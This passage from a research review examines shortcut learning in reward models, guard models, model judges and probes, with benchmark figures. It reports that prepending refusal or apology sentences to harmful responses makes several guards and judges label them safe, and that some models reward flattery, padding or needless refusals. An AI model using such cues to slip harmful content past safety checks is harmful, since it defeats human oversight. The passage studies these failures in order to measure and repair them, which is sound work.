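StableLM ranked refusals above compliant answers even when the prompt was harmless, while the model trained on Chatbot Arena data, which records users' votes between chatbots, ranked compliant answers higher even when the prompt was harmful. StableLM also did worse when the correct refusal was longer and more formatted than the harmful answer, while the last two models did worse when the refusal was shorter and plainer. Skywork did well throughout, so length and formatting had little influence on its safety rankings, although they strongly affected its rankings in other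 subjects.

That result does not rule out that Skywork relies on refusal wording, because RM-Bench varies length and formatting but not manner. For harmful prompts, the correct response is always a refusal written by GPT-4o, and the incorrect one is always a harmful answer written by a Llama model without safety training. For harmless prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses, but its instructions for the needless refusals included a fixed opening apology.

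Liu and colleagues found that the correctness scores of another model, Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, clearly separated correct from incorrect responses only in the safety part. They suggest that reward models are more aware of harmful content. But a model that recognised refusals and judged from the prompt when one is appropriate would produce the same separation.

The safety score also depends on how the two groups are combined. A model that always preferred refusals would be right on all 284 harmful prompts and wrong on all 157 harmless ones. Liu and colleagues' published safety scores weight the groups equally, so this model would score 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses RM-Bench to test a method for removing bias, follows the official scoring code and pools the prompts, so the same model would score 64%. A developer should therefore check the score for each group separately.

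*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses RM-Bench, alongside RewardBench, to evaluate reward models that write out their reasoning. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections for length bias raise accuracy on hard comparisons but consistently lower it on easy ones. The split by difficulty is useful because an average could hide that a correction had merely replaced a preference for elaborate responses with a preference for plain ones.

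### Five biases compared with human judgement

For some edits, nobody can say in advance which response should score higher. A longer answer may be padded, or it may explain something the reader needed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore relied on human judgements. They used GPT-4o to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority as the standard.

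Across the five features, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the longer response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the response with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Three model judges, including GPT-4o, chose the more flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human judgments. Even after the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, agreement among the human judges was only 72% for length and 74% for flattery.

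The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in the training data shared by all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was formatted as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data. The evidence fits this but is only correlational, and an imbalance as slight as 54.4% seems a weak explanation for so much disagreement over jargon.

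They also took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, left the chosen response unchanged, and retrained the reward models on the results. Retraining on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. Nearly all the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement changed little for length and rose by about 5 points for list formatting and 4 for flattery, but the 95% confidence intervals for all three changes include zero.

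The design of the new pairs may explain the uneven results. The added feature appears only in rejected responses, so training teaches the model to penalise it rather than ignore it. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. GPT-4o also rewrote only the rejected responses, so traces of its rewriting could reveal the label too. Adding the feature equally often to chosen and rejected responses would avoid both problems. None of the five features concerns harm or refusal, which is the main limitation for safety.

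### When a language model makes the edits

Editing by hand is slow, so most developers would use a language model, but language models change more than they are told to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to alter film reviews so that they did or did not begin with a vowel, and it also corrected the spelling. If a reward model scores text with typos lower, comparing an original with its rewrite will make the first letter seem to affect the score.

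Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let y be a response with some attribute, y′ a rewrite without it, and y″ a rewrite of y′ that puts it back. The usual estimate of the attribute's effect and the double-rewrite estimate are

single rewrite: r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

double rewrite: r(x, y″) − r(x, y′).

In one example, a review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed the opening vowel, and the second began with a vowel again. Both rewrites had correct spelling and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) gives the opening vowel an effect of −2.0. Comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) gives zero, which is almost certainly right. The researchers repeated this on many reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further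 from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method removes the effect of unintended changes that the editor makes in both directions, such as correcting spelling or tidying the layout. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if these changes do not depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the score adds to the other effects without interacting with them.

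The assumption about direction is reasonable for manner, since a model can add or remove an apology equally well, but much less so for harm. A safety-trained model asked to make a polite message insulting may soften the insult or add a warning. Making an insult polite doesn't call for a warning, so the warning would appear only in the harmful version, and rewriting twice would not cancel it. People, or a model without safety training, may have to write the harmful versions. If a model writes them, it should also write the harmless versions, so that the source doesn't reveal the label.

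Double rewriting can change conclusions about real reward models. With it, Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested, and they concluded that length bias may be mainly a product of poor measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewrites, but the reward models they tested still preferred the longer response far more often than people did. Both findings can be true, because even a mild preference for length can conflict with the judgments of readers who dislike padding.

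Another approach is to write new responses to a specification instead of editing old ones. To study how reward models learn from harmful data, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used pairs that differed in harm and told the generating model how long and how cautious each answer should be. In 1,000 medical pairs, chosen answers averaged 221 tokens and 5.8 hedging words, while rejected answers averaged 235 tokens and 5.9 hedging words. The comparison dataset was less balanced. In 41% of its pairs, only the chosen response contained an exclamation mark.

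People still need to check the results of both approaches. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a rewrite changed only the intended attribute is ultimately subjective. In the appendix of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the instruction printed for removing list formatting is instead one for removing agreeable language. This may be only a copying error, and reading a few dozen of the resulting pairs would show whether the wrong instruction was used.

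The most important check in the four-response design is the harm label. People who did not write the edits should judge each message with its opening hidden, so that an apology cannot influence them, and then judge the whole response, in case the opening changes what the message means. Kaushik and colleagues had three new workers verify every edited sentence pair and discarded about 9% of the data. Reviewers should also confirm that each opening reads as refusing or compliant, and look for unintended differences, such as a warning that appears only in the harmful versions.

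Counting words, hedges and punctuation can reveal some of these differences, but not a change in meaning. Most of Gardner and colleagues' edits took one to three minutes each. At that rate, writing three variants for each of 200 existing responses would take a manageable 10 to 30 hours, plus time for checking.

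## Refusal phrases and alarming words as stand-ins for harm

Adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful response does not make it less harmful. Researchers have tested this edit mostly on guard models and model judges, and some of these systems often judge the edited response safe. Guard models, and simpler classifiers called probes, also rely on the vocabulary and phrasing of prompts. These results are only indirect evidence about reward models. Reward models learn from similar text, and often from a judge's labels, but they need to be tested directly.

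### Refusals in the training data of guard models

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted how often refusal and harm occur together in two datasets used to train guard models. One is WildGuardMix. The other, GR-Train, is the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Like WildGuardMix, it labels responses for both harm and refusal. The counts for responses to harmful prompts were:

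| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliant, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliant, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

WildGuardMix has no harmful refusals, and in GR-Train they make up 0.6% of all refusals. The researchers attribute this to developers often collecting harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful responses from models without safety training.

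A classifier that called every refusal harmless and every compliant response harmful would correctly label 89% of these WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train. If a developer randomly paired harmless responses from WildGuardMix with harmful ones, 82% of the chosen (harmless) responses and none of the rejected ones would be refusals. Sorting by refusal alone would then rank 91% of the pairs correctly, by the formula ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|, where p_c and p_r are the refusal rates of the chosen and rejected responses.

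These figures come from labels for whole responses, so an annotator could reasonably label a response as compliant if it apologises and then gives harmful instructions. Some of the 8,341 compliant harmful responses may therefore contain refusal cues, and a search for common refusal phrases would show how many.

### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

Feng and colleagues tested whether nine guards from six families rely on refusal cues. They added a refusal sentence to each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the test split of WildGuardMix, and left the prompt and the original words of the response unchanged. They used three refusal sentences, based on the most frequent refusals in WildGuardMix. They also used three control sentences that did not refuse, such as a fact about Paris, to measure how many verdicts change simply because the response has an extra sentence.

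The failure rate is the share of all 282 responses that a guard labelled harmful at first but harmless after the addition of at least one of the three sentences. With the sentences at the start of the response, the results were:

| Guard | Training data | Harmful responses caught before the edit | Failure rate, refusal sentences | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
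| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
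| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's 37.7% failure rate combines three attempts, and a single refusal sentence flipped 26.5% of verdicts on average. But the combined rate understates the problem in one respect, because the 282 responses include those that WildGuard had missed before the edit. Of the harmful responses it had caught, it missed 56% after the edit. The low control rate shows that the refusal, rather than just the addition of a sentence, caused nearly all of these errors.

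The effect also appeared on two other test sets and when the refusal sentences were elsewhere in the response. In the three families with two sizes of guard, the smaller one's failure rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average.

These errors may occur because the guard misclassifies the whole response as a refusal. Five of the guards also output a refusal verdict, so the researchers could test this. When a refusal sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also flipped the refusal verdict in 65.5% of cases for GuardReasoner 1B, but in only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B. In the remaining cases, only the harm verdict changed, so misclassifying the response as a refusal can explain only some of the errors.

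### The comparison with Aegis2

The two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it stayed close to their control rates. Aegis2 includes 5,200 safe responses written by Gemma 2 27B. Some are direct refusals, while others explain the possible harm, offer other help or move the conversation to a safer subject. They give a guard more training examples of harmless responses that don't use a stock refusal.

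This fits the idea that one-sided training data causes the shortcut, but the comparison is only correlational. The researchers did not train the same guard on both kinds of data, and the guards they compared also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training. The large versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard exceeded their control rates by only about two percentage points, but their training data is not public. The test sentences came from WildGuard's own training data, which may have made it look worse. However, three other refusal sentences caused errors in all seven guards without Aegis2 training, so the problem is not limited to the original wording.

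The additions to Aegis2 are also all safe responses, so they reduce the share of harmless responses that are refusals but do not supply any harmful responses that contain a refusal. A cleaner experiment would train one guard twice, with and without those harmful responses, keeping the number of examples and everything else the same.

### Switching off part of a guard

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without changing the guard's weights. A guard built on a language model contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which transform the information at each position. The researchers learned an on-or-off switch for each head and neuron.

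The switches divide the guard into two complementary parts. Training pushes the part that will be kept to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, using 75 refusals and 75 compliant responses. It pushes the other part to reproduce the wrong verdicts, using up to 300 examples in which a refusal sentence had misled the guard. A penalty keeps the second part small. For GuardReasoner, the researchers instead contrasted two refusal sentences added to the same response, one that misled the guard and one that did not. After training, they permanently switched off each guard's second part, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of its components.

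They did this for the seven guards without Aegis2 training. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardTest, from about 20% to about 4% on Aegis2 Test, and from about 17% to about 4% on BeaverTails. The guards still caught 96.9% of real refusals on average, compared with 98.9% before. This suggests that a guard can recognise a refusal without treating it as proof of harmlessness.

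After the repair, the guards caught 76.7% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, up from 71.6%. Their average F1 score, which combines this share with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed at about 75%, so they must also have raised more false alarms. The researchers used the same three refusal sentences to find the components and to test the repair, so its effect on other wordings is less certain.

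A low failure rate, like a low flip rate, is of little use unless the model is also accurate. When the researchers switched off only neurons in WildGuard, its failure rate fell to zero, but the share of harmful responses it caught also fell, from 67% to 30%.

### Apologies and model judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 model judges on 2,303 response pairs. Safety annotators wrote the 576 prompts, and three people compared the responses in each pair for safety and quality.

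The first test measured whether a judge prefers an apology when nothing else differs. The researchers added an apology to the start of a response and asked the judge to compare the new version with the original. The correct verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the apologetic version minus the percentage in which it preferred the original, so a judge with no preference scores 0 and one that always prefers the apology scores 100.

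The second test used real pairs, with responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They repeated this for the other model and averaged the two changes:

| Judge | Near-identical responses | Real pairs, change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
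| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The effects in the first column are much larger because the near-identical responses give the judge little besides the apology to compare. Suppose a judge rates safety from 0 to 10 and adds 0.2 for an apology (invented figures). The apology would decide every comparison between otherwise identical responses, but it would never outweigh a safety difference of more than 0.2. The first test shows how consistently a judge prefers apologies, and the second shows how often that preference outweighs real differences. Testing a reward model on identical content has the same weakness, since even a tiny bonus for apologies would decide every ranking.

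Even the smaller effect, a change of 15 percentage points, could raise a model's win rate from 45% to 60% without changing how harmful its responses are. A judge with this preference would also mislabel some of the closer pairs in a training set, always in favour of the apologetic response.

Command R, by contrast, chose the version without the apology more often in both tests, so a reward model trained on its labels might learn to penalise apologies. Command R Plus, from the same company, had almost no preference. Because the preference for apologies is common but not universal among these judges, a developer has to measure it for the particular judge.

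How often a judge agrees with people is a poor measure of how sensitive it is to added text. The judges agreed with the human majority in 62% to 71% of cases, and those that agreed more were not reliably less sensitive. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe responses in a dataset apologise, a judge can agree with people by recognising apologies.

Several other edits had less effect on real pairs. Making a response longer without changing its meaning, or ending it with an offer of further help, moved win rates by at most two points. Adding a fake source lowered them by up to eight points. The order of the two responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but a reward model that scores each response separately cannot have this bias.

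The researchers also combined judges by majority vote. The best panel consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because some of the models' biases were opposite. It was less sensitive to the edits than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected its verdicts.

### Newer judges

All 11 of those judges are now old. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight judges, including more recent models, though not the companies' largest. They used 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to make models break their safety rules. They added one of nine fixed texts before or after a response without changing the response itself.

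They also gave most judges the same unedited response three times and recorded how often the verdicts differed. An effect smaller than this could be ordinary inconsistency. For a text that combined a refusal with a further framing of what followed, the flip rates among harmful responses that the judge had first labelled correctly were:

| Judge | Flip rate | Inconsistency on repeated input |
|---|---|---|
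| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% (measured on edited responses) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard from OpenAI, hardly changed their verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was less reliable, and a different added text flipped 12.3% of its correct verdicts. Nearly all of its errors recurred when the researchers repeated the test, so asking such a guard several times and taking the majority verdict would not help much.

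The first two rows of the table use the same model, so the difference must come from the instructions. The general instructions already told GPT-4o mini to judge the content and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. The shorter instructions told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look only for specific, usable harmful content. This change reduced the flip rate by more than 90%. A developer who labels pairs with a model judge can try it with almost no effort, but changing what a trained reward model relies on is harder.

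Some edits made judges more accurate. When Zhou and colleagues added a disclaimer to harmful responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten that it had previously missed and still flagged all the ones it had caught before. The disclaimer may have served as a cue that harmful content would follow, in which case the judge was still responding to style.

Two people checked a sample of the changed verdicts, though one labelled only part of it. By their labels, 90 of 100 were errors by the judge. The eighth judge's reported flip rate of zero is puzzling. This judge only searches for stock refusal phrases, so the added refusal should have flipped all its correct verdicts on harmful responses.

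Guards can also respond to style when there is no refusal or disclaimer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person who relabelled the rewritten responses agreed with at least 99% of the original labels in each style. Yet WildGuard missed 12% of the harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories, up from 2% for the originals. The miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark and fell from 4% to 2% for Llama Guard 3. There were only 50 harmful responses, so 2% is a single response and the smaller differences could easily be chance. Bullet points changed the results very little.

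### Question words and commands

Almost all the evidence on alarming words comes from prompt classifiers. It does not carry over directly to response pairs. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt's words can affect the ranking only in combination with something in the responses.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied six guards that classify prompts. To find words that a guard might rely on, they calculated the local mutual information between each word w and each label y in its training data:

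LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

The measure multiplies how often a word and a label occur together by the logarithm of how many times more likely the word makes the label. It favours common words. Suppose half of the words in the text occur in harmful prompts. A word that makes up 1% of the text, with 60% of its occurrences in harmful prompts, scores about 0.0011 (using natural logarithms). A word that makes up 0.01% and occurs only in harmful prompts scores about 0.00007.

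Few of the strongest cues in WildGuard's training data sound alarming. The five most associated with harmless prompts were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words associated with harmful prompts included "Write", "Create", "Generate", "of" and "the". Models wrote many of the prompts, and the harmless ones tended to be questions while the harmful ones tended to be commands, so a guard model could learn to sort prompts by grammar.

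In one test, Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless strings from 1 to 100 words associated with harm. WildGuard and NemoGuard, another guard, rejected more of the strings as the number of these words increased. The effect was much weaker with random words. This is weak evidence about normal use, since guards aren't trained to classify meaningless strings. A second test added words associated with harmless prompts to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. NemoGuard then accepted up to 135 of them, compared with about 40 for the unedited prompts, judging from its published accuracy. WildGuard accepted at most 20.

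The benchmark results suggest that WildGuard does more than count words. In XSTest, the harmful prompts contain a larger share of the words associated with harmlessness than the safe prompts do (36% compared with 29%). A guard that relied only on those words would miss most of the harmful prompts. WildGuard caught 91.5% of them, and 98.4% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

Reducing the influence of these words had mixed results. The researchers shuffled each prompt's words, which removes most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. They then subtracted part of the guard's output for the shuffled prompt from its output for the original. At full strength, correcting for the words associated with harm raised the share of alarms that were correct from 69% to 75%, averaged over six benchmarks, but lowered the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught from 94% to 86%. Correcting for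 the other group of words had the opposite effect. A shuffled prompt still contains the name of a weapon or a crime, so the subtraction removes some real evidence of harm along with the shortcut.

Single words also affect whether a language model refuses. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) scored 71,583 words by how far adding each one to a prompt moved a model's internal state towards refusal.

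Alarming words in responses have received less attention. The closest work is the profanity test on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Nobody appears to have measured how harmless uses of crime vocabulary, such as in the history of a poisoning case, affect the output of a guard or reward model when the rest of the response is held fixed.

### Probes as word counters

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal representations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. It adds little computation because the language model produces the representations anyway. A reward model has a similar final layer, but its training usually changes the rest of the model too, so it can learn features that a probe cannot.

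In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short word sequences occur with each label, scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. The probes' high accuracy was therefore no evidence that they had learned to recognize harmfulness.

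The probes did much worse on new datasets. One was trained on Llama 3.1 70B's representations of ordinary instructions and of questions from ForbiddenQuestions. It recognised only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, probably because those prompts are instructions and the probe treated them like the ordinary instructions in its training data. Questions tended to be harmless in WildGuard's data but were harmful in this probe's training data, so a classifier trained on either dataset could learn a rule that fails on the other.

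The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by turning a bomb into bread. The correct label was now "harmless". Finally, they had GPT-4o reword these neutralised prompts without changing their meaning. For probes trained with AdvBench, accuracy was as follows:

| Model under the probe | Original test prompts | Neutralised | Neutralised and reworded |
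|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes still labelled about three-quarters of the neutralised prompts harmful, and rewording the prompts removed most of these errors. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing that AdvBench's harmful prompts share. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words but do not share AdvBench's phrasing, so vocabulary also affected their predictions.

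When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently recognise harm that the probes had missed. But this test did not include the neutralised prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would have avoided the probes' false alarms.

*The Illusion of Intent*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports an even larger drop. The AUROC of its probes, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed.

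An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe still separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. Losing information would only bring AUROC down to 0.5, the value for guessing. Removing the words may also have changed the prompts in a way that reversed the ranking, for instance by leaving the harmful ones shorter or more broken. The drop shows that the probe depended on the words, but it may have learned other things too.

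Specialised vocabulary causes similar errors in probes that monitor text as it arrives. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that these probes often misclassify harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms, and proposes requiring evidence from several parts of the text before flagging it.

Probes can do better than word counts when their developers control the data more carefully. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested fixed probes on harmful and harmless prompts from an outside source. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on weighted word counts. They had therefore learned something beyond word counts that carried over to the new source.

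The same researchers had found artifacts in their own earlier tests. Some text around the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the label, and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. For a new experiment, they corrected the numbering and kept all versions of a request on the same side of the split. They then trained probes to predict from the prompt alone whether a model's response would be unsafe. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.973 among harmful requests only, so the probe could not have relied only on whether a request was harmful. Model judges had labelled these responses, and if they labelled some as safe because of refusal wording, the probe would have been trained on those errors.

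## What has been shown in reward models themselves

Most of the evidence that refusal phrases can be mistaken for harmlessness comes from guard models and model judges, and most of the evidence that it matters which model wrote each response comes from policies trained with DPO. A reward model trained on pairs differs from all of these systems, in some ways that make shortcut learning more likely and others that make it less likely.

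### How far the other findings carry over

Because the two responses in a pair share a prompt, the results on question words and alarming words in prompts should carry over only weakly to reward models. Refusal phrases usually appear in only one response of a safety pair, so the ranking loss should push a reward model to rely on them at least as much as a guard model does.

Graded scores can make a shortcut less damaging or more so. A small bonus for apologising may hardly affect pairwise accuracy, but policy training uses the scores themselves. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

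advantage = (score − average score) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four responses are equally harmless, and the two that apologise score 2.1 while the others score 2.0 (invented figures). The average is 2.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be practically the same if an apology added four points instead of 0.1. A bonus too small to show up in pairwise accuracy can therefore steer the policy whenever the sampled responses are otherwise alike.

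The content-only instructions that greatly improved one model judge are no help here, because an ordinary reward model takes no instructions.

### From DPO to a separate reward model

*More is Less* and several other experiments on generated pairs trained policies with DPO, which learns a reward implicitly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which add a scoring layer to a language model. Both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss.

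An explicit model's score is r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where h is the internal representation at the end of the text and u is the weights of the added layer. The analysis assumes that training changes only u. One training step of size η on a pair then changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η g · h(x̄, ȳ) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)),

where g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)). The score rises if the new response's representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The exact words matter only through the representation, so two paraphrases with similar representations get similar changes.

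For an implicit model, the change in a new response's reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in that response with one in the training responses. Each term's coefficient is positive if the tokens match, but can be negative if they differ and either could plausibly replace the other. Raising the reward of "I can't help with that" could therefore lower the reward of "I'm unable to assist". For one-token responses, the paper proves that an implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 50%, while an explicit model can do well if the representations are well organised.

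In a small experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

The researchers then used real datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One training set was UltraFeedback, in which models wrote the responses and GPT-4 rated them. The other was RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. Average pairwise accuracy was:

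| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
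| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Some researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The paper tests this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. An implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but could not produce any, so this explanation fails.

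Experiments with DPO therefore probably overstate how much an explicit reward model relies on exact wording, but they may not overstate how much it relies on refusal. In the small experiment, chosen and rejected responses differed only in agreement, so the model had no wrong property to learn. In safety pairs, refusing and being harmless often coincide. An explicit model that had learned to reward refusals would also reward them in wordings it had never seen, so its robustness to paraphrase would lead it to apply the shortcut to more responses. That robustness was limited, since paraphrasing and translation removed about a third of explicit models' advantage over chance on UltraFeedback. All of these results concern chat, mathematics and code, and the effects may differ in size for safety.

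### Preferring refusals or compliance

RewardBench tests safety more directly. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and used it to compare more than 80 models. The safety section has 740 pairs of responses. The correct choice is a refusal in 490 pairs and an answer in the other 250, which use harmless prompts with alarming words from XSTest. Some models did well on both groups, while others favoured refusals or compliance almost regardless of the prompt.

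As in RM-Bench, the combined score can hide a preference for refusals. A model that always ranked the refusal higher would score 66%. StableLM 2 12B Chat, which ranked refusals above answers for most of RM-Bench's harmless prompts, scored 82.6% on RewardBench's safety section. It could have reached that score by getting all 490 refusal pairs right and fewer than half of the other 250.

Reward models trained specifically on safety pairs can do better. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models, based on Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The models scored 92.3% and 94.9% on the same safety section. Even if the smaller model got every refusal pair right, it must have ranked at least 193 of the 250 answers (77%) above the refusals, so it had evidently learned more than a general preference for refusing.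 But, as with RM-Bench's safety pairs, a model could get these results just by recognising refusals and judging from the prompt when one is appropriate.

### Features inside a safety reward model

Shi and colleagues then looked inside the reward models with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Theirs had 16,384 features, with 64 active at once. For each feature i, they added up its activity over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

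s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rare features from getting extreme values. A positive s means that the feature is more active in chosen responses.

Shi and colleagues took the features with the largest positive or negative values, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and kept the 32 that were rated 5. They describe this step as removing spurious patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. A search for shortcuts would need those discarded patterns. Refusal cues would probably pass the filter, since the researchers give refusing a harmful request as a typical example of a safe feature.

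GPT-4o, for example, described their top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet its s is +0.59, which means it is more active in the safer responses. This may be because the feature responds to refusals that name the harm they decline to help with. Testing it on harmful responses with and without a refusal phrase would help settle this.

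To check that the features matter, the researchers ranked the training pairs by how strongly the 32 features favoured the chosen response. They reversed the labels of the top pairs and trained new reward models. With 5% of labels reversed, the smaller model's RewardBench scores were:

| Labels reversed | Safety | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random pairs | 92.8% | 84.1% |
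| Pairs selected by the reward model's score gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Pairs selected by the 32 features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

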